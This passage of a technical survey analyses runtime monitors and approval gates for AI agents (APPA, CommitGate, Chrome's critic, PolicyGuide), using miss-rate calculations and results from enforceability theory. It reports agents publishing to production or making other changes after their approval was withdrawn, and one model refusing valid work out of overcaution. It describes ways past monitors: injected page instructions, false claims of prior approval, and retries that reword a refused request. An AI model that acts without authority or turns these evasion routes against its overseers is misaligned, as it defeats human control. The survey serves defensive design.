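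According to Parker, the variant of the critic vets the planner's choice of site first. This presumably happens on Google's servers, but the browser code that adds the site doesn't confirm that it happened. If the vetting failed, the browser would admit any site a misled planner requested, except those that its fixed checks block or refer to the user. Anderson's requirement that a monitor always be invoked would then depend on a server outside the browser.

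An attacker may also be able to bypass the models. The Hacker News' *New Chrome Vulnerability Let Malicious Extensions Escalate Privileges via Gemini Panel* (2026) describes a flaw that let a malicious extension insert code into Chrome's Gemini panel. The extension could then have used the panel's privileges to take screenshots of any website or read local files, without deceiving the planner, the critic or the gating function. Google fixed the flaw in January 2026.

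### Tests from outside Google

Google tests the agent with automated attacks hosted on fake malicious sites and measures how often the attacks succeed, but neither of its posts gives the results. No miss rate for the critic or the gating function appears to be public. Google offers up to $20,000 to researchers who demonstrate a breach of the agent's security boundaries.

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (2026), Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven browsers, including Chrome with Gemini, in January and February of that year. In the attack they studied, a malicious page displays a frame from a sensitive site, such as the user's bank. When the user asks the agent to summarise the page, hidden instructions tell it to include the bank's frame and type the summary into a form, which sends it to the attacker.

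They carried out the full attack only on OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas. They found that Chrome with Gemini also met the preconditions, so the attack could work there if the prompt injection succeeded. They didn't establish whether the critic would have vetoed the typing.

The full version of Agent Origin Sets should prevent this attack by hiding the bank's frame from the model, unless the gating function has admitted the bank. The finding fits Parker's statement that the first version lacked a read-only set. Chromium's code includes an option to black out frames from other sites in the agent's screenshots, but it is part of a feature that was still off by default in June.

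*ceLLMate* (2025) takes the decision about access away from the running agent. A model chooses a policy for the user's task, and the browser enforces it on every request to a website. The paper reports that current models choose suitable policies with high accuracy. This design avoids the risk that a misled gating function adds sites partway through a task, but it may work poorly with a payment site that nobody could have named at the start.

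Origin sets also don't control which data moves between the sites they admit. Wang and colleagues built SOPGuard to control this. It labels everything the agent reads with its origin, and carries those labels over to any text the agent produces from that material. When the agent tries to write labelled text to a different origin, SOPGuard stops and prompts the user.

SOPGuard would catch Maya's address on its way from the shop to the coupon site, even if the gating function had admitted both sites. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, it reduced unauthorised transfers in BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, to zero. It increased running time by 2% to 6%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before.

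But SOPGuard would also interrupt the ordinary part of Maya's purchase. The kettle's name comes from the review site, so typing it into the shop's search box moves data between origins and requires her approval. Chrome's gating function decides once per site, so she wouldn't see that prompt, but only the critic would check each later transfer to that site.

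## APPA and CommitGate: exceptions that cover a single call

When Chrome's gating function admits a website, the agent can use that site for the rest of the task. Two research systems from 2026 make each approval much narrower. APPA lets an approver waive a rule about who may receive data, but only for one tool call. CommitGate checks, as a change takes effect, that a valid approval still covers exactly that change.

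### Labels that only get stricter

APPA keeps a label for everything the agent has read so far. The label has two parts: R, the set of people who may read the data, and t, a trust level such as "trusted" or "suspicious". When the agent reads something new, APPA combines the new label with the current one:

(R, t) ∧ (R′, t′) = (R ∩ R′, min(t, t′))

Only people in both sets remain readers, and the lower trust level applies. Before a call that sends data, APPA's code checks that every recipient is in R and that t is high enough for the tool.

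With such labels, an agent gradually loses the ability to act. After it reads one suspicious web page, it may be unable to write to an internal database for the rest of the run. *APPA* proves that further reading cannot repair this, because each read either leaves the label unchanged or makes it stricter. A call that fails the check now will therefore also fail it later.

APPA checks the label that a call would produce, because some tools read and send in one step. One of its test tools reads a confidential finance file and e-mails it to outside lawyers. A check on the current label would allow the call, since the agent hasn't read the file yet. APPA adds the file's label before checking, so it blocks the call. It also checks what each tool returns before the agent can read it.

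### Authorities and mandates

When a call fails the check, APPA lists the agent's options. The agent may need to complete a missing step, such as logging a clearance, or pass the data through a filter that removes the confidential parts. It can read sensitive data in a separate branch of the conversation, so that the stricter label applies to that branch instead of the main one. It can also ask an authority for a ruling.

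An authority is an approver the organisation has registered in advance. It can be a fixed rule, a person or a language model acting as judge. Each authority has a mandate that defines the exceptions it may grant: which recipients it may approve, how low a trust level it may accept, and which requirements about earlier steps it may waive. APPA's code checks every ruling against the mandate, so even if an attacker fools a judge, the judge can't approve a recipient outside that mandate.

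A mandate lists what an authority may approve, so an exception that nobody foresaw stays blocked. Claude Code's deny rules list only what the classifier may not approve, which leaves it able to approve anything their author forgot.

### One e-mail, blocked and then sent

Suppose Maya asks an assistant to look up a customer's support ticket and e-mail a description of the fault to Ben, who works for a supplier. This follows an example in *APPA*, with the people added.

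1. At the start, the label allows any reader.
2. The agent proposes to fetch the ticket. The tool's declaration allows only employees to read tickets, so the call would reduce R to employees. The agent accepts this, and can no longer post to the project's public issue list.
3. The agent proposes the e-mail. Ben is not in R, so APPA blocks the call and reports that a ruling could clear it.
4. APPA writes out the exact call, including the address and the text, and submits it to the support manager, whose mandate covers this supplier's addresses.
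5. The manager approves. APPA records the ruling and dispatches the e-mail in one step.

The ruling doesn't add Ben to R. To send him a second message, or the same one again, the agent needs another ruling. It also can't alter the text after the manager approves it, because the ruling covers only the call that APPA wrote out.

The agent could have kept its access to the public issue list by reading the ticket in a branch. In the strictest version, the branch can return only values such as a yes or no, a number within a range or a choice from a list. A planted instruction can't pass through that format, though it could still make the branch return a false answer.

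### What the theorem covers

Under APPA's main theorem, a call that breaks a rule on recipients or trust can run only by using up rulings on that exact call. Those rulings don't change any labels or cover later calls. An attacker who controls everything the agent reads can therefore get such a call through only if the registered mandates allow someone to approve an exception to each rule it breaks.

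The proof assumes that APPA's own code, the registered authorities and filters, and the declarations of what each tool reads are all correct. If someone wrongly declares that a tool that both reads and sends data handles only public data, the check before the call passes, and the check on the result comes after the data has left. The theorem also doesn't cover calls that break no rule, because they need no ruling.

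Within a mandate, everything depends on the authority's judgement, so a mandate that covers any recipient would limit very little. *APPA* acknowledges that a model acting as an authority can err, but its experiments don't measure how often.

### How an approval goes stale

APPA's single step ends when it dispatches the call. The outside service acts on the call afterwards, when the approval may no longer apply. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about this kind of failure in three agent products, all since fixed. The table shows four of them.

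| Product | What the approval covered | What ran |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | An action waiting in a queue | The action, after the policy had become stricter |
| OpenClaw | `sh ./script.sh` | The same command, after someone had rewritten the script |
| Cursor | The command on the screen | The command with arguments that the screen didn't show |
| Claude Code | A plugin at one fixed version | The latest code on a branch with the same name |

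In five of the 17 cases, including the first two rows, the approval still applied after something it depended on had changed. In the other 12, nothing had changed, but the product ran something the approval didn't cover. Thirteen of the advisories concern OpenClaw, so they show how such failures happen but not how common they are.

The first two failures involve the same gap between check and use that Linux security modules close inside the kernel. The gap can be much longer for an agent, which may plan, call other tools or delegate work between receiving an approval and acting on it.

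### Five conditions at the moment of effect

CommitGate guards the service that makes a change permanent, such as a ticket system or a code repository. It collects signed statements from the services that own the relevant facts, so the agent can't supply them itself. Suppose an agent has approval to close ticket 42, which was at version 7 when the approver looked at it.

| Condition | What must be true |
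|---|---|
| Grant | The approval is still in force and names this exact change |
| Premises | The ticket is still at version 7 |
| Dependencies | Any step that had to finish first has finished |
| Binding | The request has the approved target, operation and content |
| Eligibility | Nobody has cancelled the worker or branch making the request |

CommitGate requires all the statements to belong to the same approval. Suppose the ticket moves to version 8, and the approver grants a second approval for that version, then revokes it. The first approval, for an earlier version, is still in force, and the second one's premise, version 8, is current. A program that checked each condition separately could combine the two and accept the change, although no live approval covers version 8. CommitGate rejects the combination but accepts the change if another complete approval covers it.

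The service validates the approval in the same indivisible operation as the write, because the approver could revoke the approval just after an earlier check. This is harder when a different service holds the approval, so that service issues a reservation, a single-use permit for the exact change that expires after a set time. A reservation can remain valid after a revocation until it expires, so an approver who reconsiders after one second may be too late to stop a change under a ten-second reservation.

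Santos-Grueiro gives machine-checked proofs that no change gets through without a complete approval. The proofs assume that the services are honest, that the policy lists every relevant fact, and that no change can bypass the check.

### What agents do when an approval disappears

Santos-Grueiro first tested whether agents would stop by themselves. Five models worked on 18 tasks, with instructions to make a change only while its approval and conditions held. Partway through, the test withdrew the approval or changed a fact it depended on. Depending on the run, the agent received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for checking the current status. The table shows how many runs completed the task with an unauthorised change when the service itself didn't check authorisation.

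| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because its provider's safety filter refused some of the runs.

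The results in the first column are partly due to information the agents didn't have. In 22 of the 36 cases, nothing the agent could read would have revealed the change. In the other 14, an ordinary read or wait would have revealed it, but GPT still completed 8 of them without authority, and Sonnet completed 9. The status tool helped only the models that used it. GPT checked it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, and Sonnet did so in 12.

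An explicit warning can also make a model too cautious. In a separate test, each model received a validation result and had to proceed or stop without checking again. GPT proceeded in only 4 of the 215 cases where the approval was invalid, but it also stopped in all 54 cases where nothing was wrong. Qwen proceeded in 207 of the 215 invalid cases.

In a more realistic test, agents fixed bugs, tested the code and published it. The approval for publishing to production disappeared without notice after the agent had read it. When the service checked only the state of the repository, GPT, Fable and Sonnet published to production anyway in all 12 of their runs. Their code passed its tests, so a benchmark that measured only working code would have counted these runs as successes. With CommitGate, none of the 12 runs reached production. In eleven, the agent published to a staging site, which had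 its own approval and was the fallback named in the instructions. In the other, the agent stopped.

### What the service can enforce

The enforcement studies tested whether the service refuses an unauthorised change that the agent has submitted. In the first study, three services each received four authorised and four unauthorised requests.

| Check | Authorised changes applied | Unauthorised changes applied |
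|---|---|---|
| None | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Recheck of the resource before the write | 12 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Full check by the service during the write | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| CommitGate, then the same check by the service | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

The third row shows that a service can get the same protection without CommitGate if it performs the full check itself. CommitGate's contribution is shared code that works with different services and reports which evidence is missing.

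The second study used LangChain, a popular framework for building agents. Its approval feature shows the ticket's state when the agent asks for a write, then runs the write after approval without reading the ticket again. The test changed the facts between these two steps, and LangChain applied all 28 of the resulting unauthorised writes on its own and none with CommitGate attached.

The scoring used the same rules as the service, so these zeros show that the code applies its policy. They don't show that a real organisation's policy would include every relevant fact, and they aren't estimates of a miss rate, as the guardian models' figures are. The service can still fail when approvals are badly specified. When the approvals in the first study carried only a sequence number, the service accepted one change's approval for a different change. Including the full change in each approval fixed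 this.

### When a model opens a whole tool

*POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) also lets a model decide when an agent may act, but its approvals specify only a tool. It is designed for customer-service agents, which have to follow procedures such as checking a customer's identity before changing a booking. A model first turns the company's policy into a graph of steps. During the conversation, a verifier model works out which step each request has reached. If it judges that a tool's prerequisites are met, the software lets the agent call that tool.

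The verifier also gives the agent the arguments to use, but the gate doesn't enforce them. If the verifier approves a $40 refund on one order, the refund tool opens, and the gate would let the agent refund $400 or choose another order.

The gate is weaker still after a refusal. If the agent calls a closed tool that changes data, the software blocks the call and runs the verifier again. It then stops intercepting such calls until the user's next message, so that the agent can correct itself without repeated interruptions. Kang and colleagues forced retries from 13 saved points in conversations. All 13 single retries ran, as did all 130 calls when they forced ten at each point. Calls to a different closed tool also ran every time.

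A refusal can therefore open more tools than an approval, which opens only one. After a refusal, all the tools that change data stay open until the customer writes again, except the one that transfers the customer to a human. An agent that follows the verifier's advice won't exploit this, and Kang and colleagues describe the gate as advisory. PolicyGuide also fails open when the verifier crashes.

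### How far a wrong approval reaches

| | APPA | CommitGate | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an approval covers | One call, exactly as written | One change, exactly as specified | One tool, with any arguments |
| How long it lasts | A single dispatch | Until someone revokes it or a condition fails; a reservation lasts for one use or until it expires | Until the verifier next updates its decision, normally at the user's next message |
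| What limits the approver | Its mandate | The service's policy on whose approvals count | The list of tools that change data |

Suppose the $40 refund was a mistake that the customer had talked the approver into. APPA would allow the refund once if the approver's mandate covered such refunds. Nobody could withdraw the ruling, because APPA uses it in the same step in which it is made. CommitGate would also allow the refund, since it checks that an approval is genuine and current, not that it is wise. But a supervisor who noticed in time could revoke the approval, unless a reservation was already in force. In PolicyGuide, the mistake would open the refund tool for any amount.

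In CommitGate, an approval can authorise the same change again while its conditions still hold, unless the policy makes the approval single-use. Tying the approval to the ticket's version usually prevents this, because the first write creates a new version. In APPA, a call that a ruling allowed can have a lasting effect by meeting a condition for a later call. For example, if a later call must wait until the e-mail has gone out, it may run once the e-mail is sent.

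In *NOMOS*, a user's confirmation covers one attempt to change data, even if the attempt fails, because an agent that retries by itself can drift from what the user approved. Codex's override also covers only one retry.

### The cost in completed tasks and time

APPA's effect on task completion depends on the benchmark. On AgentThreatBench, an existing set of 24 tasks with planted attacks, agents given ordinary instructions completed 83–92% of tasks without protection and 64–76% with APPA. Some of that loss comes from the scoring, which required exact phrases that APPA's fixed-format answers lacked. On Bench-Corp, a set of 20 office tasks that APPA's developers designed to exercise its features, agents completed 90–92.5% of tasks with the rules off and 88–90% with them on.

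No attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs across the two benchmarks. With the rules off, attacks succeeded in 30–39.5% of the Bench-Corp runs. The 1,320 protected runs repeated only 44 task designs, so they can't rule out rarer failures.

Most of the tasks completed on Bench-Corp depended on APPA's ways to proceed after a block. With GPT-5.6 Luna, completion fell from 88% to 56.5% when the agent couldn't use branches, and to 35% when it couldn't carry out the suggested remedies, which include rulings. Successful attacks stayed at zero in both cases, so the exceptions made the agent more useful without letting any of these attacks through. *APPA* reports no delay figures.

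CommitGate refused none of the valid writes in the 18-task study. When a refusal left a permitted way to finish, GPT found it in 30 of 42 cases and Qwen in 9. A strict condition can still block harmless work. In the LangChain tests, changing a field the agent had never read invalidated an approval, because the approval covered the whole version of the ticket. When 16 workers tried to update the same ticket at once, only one succeeded, and the others would have needed new approvals.

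The full sequence of checking, reserving and writing took about 47–57 milliseconds. On average, CommitGate added less than one millisecond compared with a simpler program that made the same decisions. Waiting for a person's approval would take far longer.

PolicyGuide increased task completion because its verifier also guides the agent through the procedure. Averaged over airline, retail and telecom, the share of tasks that the agent completed in all four attempts rose from 42% to 62%. Persuasive customers got a forbidden change in 8.7% of attempts, compared with 20% without PolicyGuide. But conversations took about five and a half times as long, and the verifier cost between $0.34 and $0.56 per task. PolicyGuard, an earlier system from the same group, consults a model only when the agent tries to change data. The version that *NOMOS* tested increased the average running time by 74%.

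## How much gets through when a monitor blocks and when it approves

APPA and CommitGate limit what one mistaken approval allows, but they don't make the approver less likely to err. How much those errors matter depends on what would have happened to each action without the monitor.

### The same monitor in two roles

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions. As in the Codex snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, the static policy allows 9,280 of them and the other 720 fall outside it. Assume that each group contains 10 dangerous actions, and that in both groups the monitor misses 10% of dangerous actions and blocks 0.4% of harmless ones.

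The counts of dangerous actions are invented. The error rates are close to published ones, but the published rates come from two different products. Auto mode's classifier had a false-alarm rate of 0.4% in Anthropic's March test, and the Codex reviewer missed 9.7% of OpenAI's synthetic overeager actions.

| Inside the static policy | Outside the static policy | Dangerous actions that run | Harmless actions blocked |
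|---|---|---|---|
| All run | All refused | 10 | 710 |
| Monitor can veto | All refused | 1 | 747 |
| All run | Monitor can approve | 11 | 3 |
| Monitor can veto | Monitor can approve | 2 | 40 |
| All run | A person can approve | 18.6 | 0 (assumed) |

These are expected values, with the harmless actions rounded. The person in the last row catches 13.6% of dangerous actions, the same rate as the testers in Anthropic's study. The study did not report how many harmless commands the testers refused, so the table assumes they refused none.

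The monitor is equally accurate in both roles, but its errors have different consequences. Letting it veto actions the policy allows stops 9 dangerous actions that would otherwise have run, but also blocks 37 harmless ones. Letting it approve actions the policy would refuse allows 707 more harmless actions, along with one dangerous action that the policy would have stopped. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the dangerous action does. Deleting a production database could easily do more harm than refusing 707 harmless requests.

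The veto also produces more false alarms. Of the 46 actions that the monitor blocks inside the policy, only 9 are dangerous, or about 20%. Outside it, 9 of the 12 blocked actions are dangerous, or about 76%. This is because dangerous actions are rarer inside the policy, at about one in 930 compared with one in 72 outside it.

The fourth row looks best because the monitor's veto compensates for its mistaken approvals. That depends on where the danger lies. With *a* dangerous actions inside the policy, *b* outside and a miss rate of *m*, the expected number that run is:

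veto inside, refuse outside: *m* × *a*  
run all inside, approve outside: *a* + *m* × *b*  
veto inside, approve outside: *m* × (*a* + *b*)

If *m* is below *a* / (*a* + *b*), using the monitor in both roles lets fewer dangerous actions through than having no monitor and refusing everything outside. The threshold is 50% with 10 dangerous actions in each group, but 10% with 2 inside and 18 outside. In the second case, this monitor would be no safer than plain refusal, though it would still allow far more harmless work.

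The snapshot can be used to estimate *b* roughly. The Codex reviewer denied 7 of the 720 requests, which would correspond to about 5 dangerous requests at the error rates assumed here, so 10 may be too many. The snapshot can't be used to estimate *a*, because the reviewer never examined the other 9,280 actions.

### When the monitor stops working

Someone might find a way to mislead the monitor. In Ray's tests, a short false claim of prior approval raised most judges' miss rates by 20 to 60 percentage points. The table uses a 50-point increase as the middle case and complete failure as the worst case.

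| Arrangement | Misses 10% | Misses 60% | Misses everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse outside, no monitor | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Veto inside, refuse outside | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| Run all inside, approve outside | 11 | 16 | 20 |
| Veto inside, approve outside | 2 | 12 | 20 |
| Run all inside, person approves outside | 18.6 | 18.6 | 18.6 |

The main argument for restrict-only monitors, shown in the last column, is that the system is no less safe than it was under the static policy alone, however badly the veto works. A designer can rely on this without knowing anything about the monitor. But the figures of 11 and 2 for the approving arrangements depend on a miss rate estimated from known attacks. Anthropic itself warns against treating the 7% miss rate in Apollo's tests as the rate on real traffic.

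A monitor can also fail by blocking everything. The veto arrangement then stops all 10,000 actions, while the approving arrangement falls back to the static policy and lets 9,280 run. An attacker who only wants to disrupt the work would therefore do more damage to a system with a veto.

The main reply to the argument is that few developers refuse everything outside the policy. Most ask a person instead, and if that person is as careless as the testers, 18.6 dangerous actions run. Replacing that person with a monitor that can approve actions reduces this to 11 if the monitor works, and raises it to 20, only 1.4 more, if the monitor fails completely. Some users have no person checking actions to begin with. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either run Claude Code in `bypassPermissions` mode or told it to stop asking about shell commands.

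The reply depends on how often the person is assumed to catch dangerous actions. At the testers' early catch rate of about 17%, 18.3 dangerous actions would run. After 50 or more prompts, their rate was about 5%, which gives 19.5. Auto mode's rate did not change with the length of the session. But with a reviewer who caught 95%, only 10.5 would run, fewer than with the approving monitor at its best. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

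A monitor's failures may also be more clustered than a person's. A tired developer might approve a bad command in one project on one afternoon, but a text that fools a guardian model may fool every copy of it, and an attacker can reuse the text until the vendor fixes the problem. An average of 11 could therefore combine many good weeks with a few in which the monitor stops nothing.

### Two checks on one action

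A cautious designer might require both the monitor and a person to approve each action. If the monitor misses 10% of dangerous actions and the person misses 86.4%, the share that gets past both is the product of the two rates, 8.6%, only if their errors are independent.

In the tester study, the testers' and the classifier's errors were not independent. If they had been, the testers would have stopped about 16 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed, but they stopped only 6. Requiring both to approve a command therefore raises the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%, rather than the 90.5% expected with independent errors. If the sessions were independent, chance alone would produce a shortfall this large less than 1% of the time. Some commands probably look harmless to both people and models.

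Ray gives limits that hold however the errors are related. If two checks have miss rates *m*₁ and *m*₂, the chance that both miss the same dangerous action lies between these values:

max(0, *m*₁ + *m*₂ − 1) ≤ P(both miss) ≤ min(*m*₁, *m*₂)

If two monitors each miss 10% of the actions they should catch, the share that both miss can be anywhere from 0 to 10%, and would be 1% if their misses were independent. Testing each monitor separately cannot show where in that range the pair falls. In the tester study, the possible range was 0 to 11.0% and the result was 10.4%, close to the worst case.

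The second monitor may also add false alarms. If either monitor can block an action and each has a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, together they block between 0.4% and 0.8% of harmless actions, which is between 37 and 74 of the actions the policy allows.

Adding a second monitor cannot improve safety if approval from either one is enough, because a dangerous action then needs only one mistaken approval. If each monitor misses 10% of dangerous actions, the combined miss rate is between 10% and 20%. The same applies when an agent can choose which reviewer to ask, or can ask a second after the first refuses.

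Adding monitors also has a limited benefit if they all read the same information. Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical theorem of statistics, to show that each miss rate has a lowest possible false-alarm rate, which no combination of these monitors can beat. Existing monitors may fall well short of this limit, so combining them can still help. Improving beyond the limit requires giving a monitor more information.

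To tell whether a tool call is authorised, a monitor must see the call's context and be able to use it, as an experiment by Ray illustrates. The experiment paired each of 123 tool calls with two contexts, one in which the instruction came from the user and one in which it came from untrusted tool output. The call was identical in both, so a monitor that read only the call could do no better than guess. With the context, a 7-billion-parameter model gave the unauthorised version the higher risk score in 116 of the 123 pairs. A 3-billion-parameter model did so in only 15 and gave both versions the same score in the other 108.

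### Several attempts at one action

An agent that meets a refusal can try again. If each attempt has an independent chance *m* of getting past the monitor, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ

With a 10% miss rate, at least one of three attempts succeeds 27.1% of the time, as in the Codex example. If the agent in the calculation tried every dangerous action the monitor judged three times, the veto arrangement would let through 2.7 dangerous actions instead of 1, the approving arrangement 12.7 instead of 11, and the monitor in both roles 5.4 instead of 2.

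Independence is doubtful here too, because the same model judges every attempt. If it always gives the same answer to the same kind of request, three attempts succeed no more often than one, which is 10% of the time. If no two attempts ever succeed in the same case, at least one of the three succeeds 30% of the time. As long as each attempt has a 10% chance overall, the true figure lies between 10% and 30%, so the 27.1% that assumes independence is near the top of the range.

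The larger risk is that the miss rate rises with each attempt, because a refusal often comes with a reason that the agent can use to rewrite the request. If the miss rate rose from 10% on the first attempt to 20% on the second and 30% on the third, at least one of the three would get through about half the time.

Risk can also accumulate without retries. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous and the monitor independently misses 10% of those, it has about a 9.5% chance of letting at least one through in a run of 1,000 actions.

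A designer can avoid assuming independence by dividing the acceptable risk among the actions. To keep the risk at 5% over 20 actions, the monitor may miss at most 0.25% of dangerous actions at each step. Ray describes how to choose a threshold that meets such a target, provided that the dangerous examples used to set it resemble those the monitor will meet later. For a target of 0.25%, the method needs at least 399 dangerous examples, and with fewer it can only block everything. Ray's main test set had 35 dangerous examples. Even with a target of 5% for a single action, all 23 judges got thresholds that blocked every action.

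An attacker can undo the guarantee by changing what the monitor reads. If the attack raises the miss rate by as much as 5 percentage points at each step, the bound over 20 actions rises from 5% to 105%, so it no longer guarantees anything.

### What halting a run can enforce

Even a monitor that never misjudged a step could not enforce every policy. In 2000, Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that watch a program step by step and halt it before it breaks a rule. He proved that such a monitor can enforce a policy only if the policy meets three conditions:

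- It judges each run separately, without comparing it with other runs the program might have made.
- Once a run has broken the policy, no later step can repair the violation.
- Every violation becomes definite after a finite number of steps.

Policies of this kind, called safety properties, require that some bad thing never happens. One of Schneider's examples forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs to record only whether the program has read a file, and can halt it at the first attempt to send after that.

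In another example, a seller has taken a customer's payment. A monitor can block everything the seller does except delivering the service, but it cannot make the seller deliver. If the seller stops, the monitor has no step to block and the customer has paid for nothing. Likewise, if a coding agent must run the tests after every change, its monitor can prevent it from publishing untested code but cannot ensure that the tests ever run.

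The theorem supports restrict-only designs in two ways. First, ruling out more runs never violates a safety property, so an overly strict monitor still enforces the policy. Second, several monitors working together enforce all their policies at once, which extends the intersection result from single calls to whole runs. Schneider notes the drawback that a monitor that allows no runs at all would satisfy any such policy.

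The theorem assumes that the monitor sees every relevant step, can stop the program and is safe from tampering. The second assumption fails for some policies. A rule that nobody may wait more than ten seconds for a resource is a safety property, but no monitor can enforce it by halting the program, because time keeps passing. A monitor can enforce a limit of ten execution steps. For an agent with a shell, the hardest assumption to meet is that the monitor sees every relevant step. The rule against sending messages works only if the monitor recognises every way to send one, and Schneider warns that some may be hidden deep in the system.

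### What editing a run can add

Most agent monitors can refuse a single call without halting the run, and some can also rewrite calls. In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) model such monitors as machines that receive the program's actions and produce an edited sequence. A truncation automaton can only halt the program. A suppression automaton can also drop individual actions, an insertion automaton can also add actions, and an edit automaton can do both.

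To compare these machines, Ligatti and colleagues set two requirements. Soundness means that the edited sequence of actions always obeys the policy. Transparency means that the monitor preserves the meaning of any sequence that already obeyed it. Without transparency, a monitor that produced no actions could enforce any policy, which would make the comparison pointless.

How much a monitor gains from being able to drop and insert actions depends on how strictly one reads transparency. If the monitor must let each action of a compliant run through before it considers the next, and the program may attempt any sequence of actions, these abilities add nothing, and every kind of monitor can enforce the safety properties and no others.

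If the monitor only has to produce an equivalent sequence of actions, the extra powers help. For example, a policy might require users to log in with authentication, on a system where an unauthenticated login followed by an authenticated one has the same effect as the authenticated login alone. A truncation automaton cannot accept the unauthenticated login, because the user might never authenticate, and it cannot halt the program, because that would block an authenticated login that might follow. A suppression automaton can drop the unauthenticated login and wait for an authenticated one.

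An edit automaton can hold actions back. Ray considers the rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. An edit automaton can enforce this rule by buffering the payment until the confirmation arrives. A monitor that must decide on each call immediately cannot, because the confirmation may never come after it allows a payment, and blocking the payment may spoil a run that would have complied.

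The strict reading usually applies to agents. Ligatti and colleagues recommend it for interactive programs that need an action's result to continue, and an agent typically waits for each tool's result before it chooses the next call. If the agent needs the payment receipt to write the confirmation, a monitor that holds the payment until it sees the confirmation will wait forever.

Static limits on a program can extend what a monitor enforces by guaranteeing steps that the monitor cannot force. For example, a monitor that can only halt a program normally cannot enforce the rule that the program must close every file it has opened by the time it exits, because opening a file breaks the rule until the program closes it. If someone has already modified the program so that it always closes its files before exiting, the monitor can safely let it open them.

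Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, tested a gate that can refuse an agent's actions on multi-step projects, where the agent must do each step once, in order and only on request. Given only the transcript and not reasoning before each turn, Qwen3-235B completed 38% of projects without error. An accurate checklist raised this to 55%, explicit instructions at each turn to 84%, and a gate that also refused wrong steps to 98%. The gate could not repair steps that the agent left out. On another benchmark, where the right moment to act depended on interpreting free text, enforcing a model's judgement made a smaller agent do worse than it did with the transcript alone.

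### When a refusal changes the next proposal

The calculation at the start of this section assumes that the agent proposes the same 10,000 actions whatever the monitor does. Ray proves that this assumption can hide differences that no amount of testing without the monitor would reveal.

The proof compares two small systems in which an agent makes two proposals. In both, the first proposal has a fixed chance of being dangerous, such as 20%, and the monitor's score doesn't indicate whether it is. If the first proposal runs, the second is always harmless. Records made without a monitor are therefore the same for both systems, and so are the monitor's error rates.

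The systems differ only after a block. In system A, the agent then proposes something harmless. In system B, half of its new proposals are dangerous. To let nothing dangerous through, the monitor has to block the first proposal in A but both proposals in B. It then blocks an average of 0.8 harmless proposals in A and 1.3 in B. A designer who has only records from unmonitored runs and the monitor's scores cannot determine which average to expect.

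The result shows that unmonitored records can be insufficient, but not that they always mislead. They would be a good guide if an agent ignored refusals and carried on with its plan. But in Ray's own reruns, some attacks succeeded only with a gate, which shows that real agents do react.

This makes the figure of 10 dangerous actions without a working monitor less reassuring. Suppose the static policy refuses another 10, and half of those refusals lead the agent to try a dangerous action that the policy permits. With no monitor, or one that misses everything, 15 dangerous actions then run instead of 10. The policy still permits only the same calls, but it doesn't limit how often the agent proposes a dangerous one. With a working veto, the five extra attempts would add only 0.5 dangerous actions on average.

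A monitor can reduce the problem by keeping a record of what it has refused. Ray calculates the effect in a model in which the agent retries once. The second proposal gets the same low risk score whatever came before, but it is dangerous 60% of the time after a suspicious first proposal and 2% after an ordinary one. With the risk held to 5%, the best monitor that keeps a record blocks an average of 0.55 harmless proposals per run. The average is 0.86 for a monitor that uses only the current score and the step number, and 1.14 for one with a single fixed threshold. The agent is invented, but the results show why a reviewer should know about earlier denials.

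Ray recommends that developers report whether the agent can see refusals, and that they run the same tasks with and without the monitor. A miss rate from a fixed list of commands, like the 11% in the tester study, cannot replace that comparison.

### When no single call is wrong

All the miss rates so far rest on the assumption that a monitor could recognise the danger in a single action. Pandey and colleagues study failures in which each call passes its own check but the calls together break the user's policy. A monitor could catch some of these failures.

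In one test, the user let an agent share a limited amount of calendar information. Each disclosure was acceptable on its own, but the total could exceed the limit. Without a guard, Qwen3-30B exceeded it in 22 of 60 runs, while Gemma 4 never did, with or without a guard. A guard that checked whether each action fitted the task only reduced Qwen3-30B's violations to 20. A guard that kept a running total stopped every violation and blocked none of the 120 harmless control runs. The policy is a safety property in Schneider's sense, so a monitor that keeps track of earlier disclosures can enforce it.

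The scheduling assistant described earlier, whose offers leak why a slot is busy, presents a harder problem. In simplified notation, its policy says that for any two runs *t* and *t*′:

if request(*t*) = request(*t*′) and free(*t*) = free(*t*′), then offer(*t*) = offer(*t*′)

If the offers differ although the request and the free slots are the same, something else must have affected the assistant's choice.

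A monitor that examines each run alone cannot detect this. Any run makes the same offer as itself, so a single run always satisfies the policy. A monitor that never raises a false alarm must therefore accept every run, including both runs in a leaking pair. This holds whether the monitor is a script, a person or any future model, and whether it blocks or approves. In the calculation, every such monitor counts as missing all failures of this kind.

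The theorem applies only when the monitor never raises false alarms and the policy leaves the assistant some choice. A monitor that could raise false alarms might block every offer after the assistant had read a confidential entry, which would prevent the leak but also block most of the assistant's useful work. If a static rule required the assistant to offer the earliest free slot, a monitor could check each offer against the calendar without a second run.

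Pandey and colleagues surveyed six published guard designs and found that none compares runs, though they judged the designs from their descriptions and did not run the software. A language model may give different answers to the same request by chance, so a difference between two runs is only statistical evidence of a leak. The group's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.6 found no leak in 80 runs, which is consistent with a leak rate of up to 3.7%. An early analysis had seemed to find a leak, but the program behind it was counting a word whose phrasing happened to differ between the two conditions.

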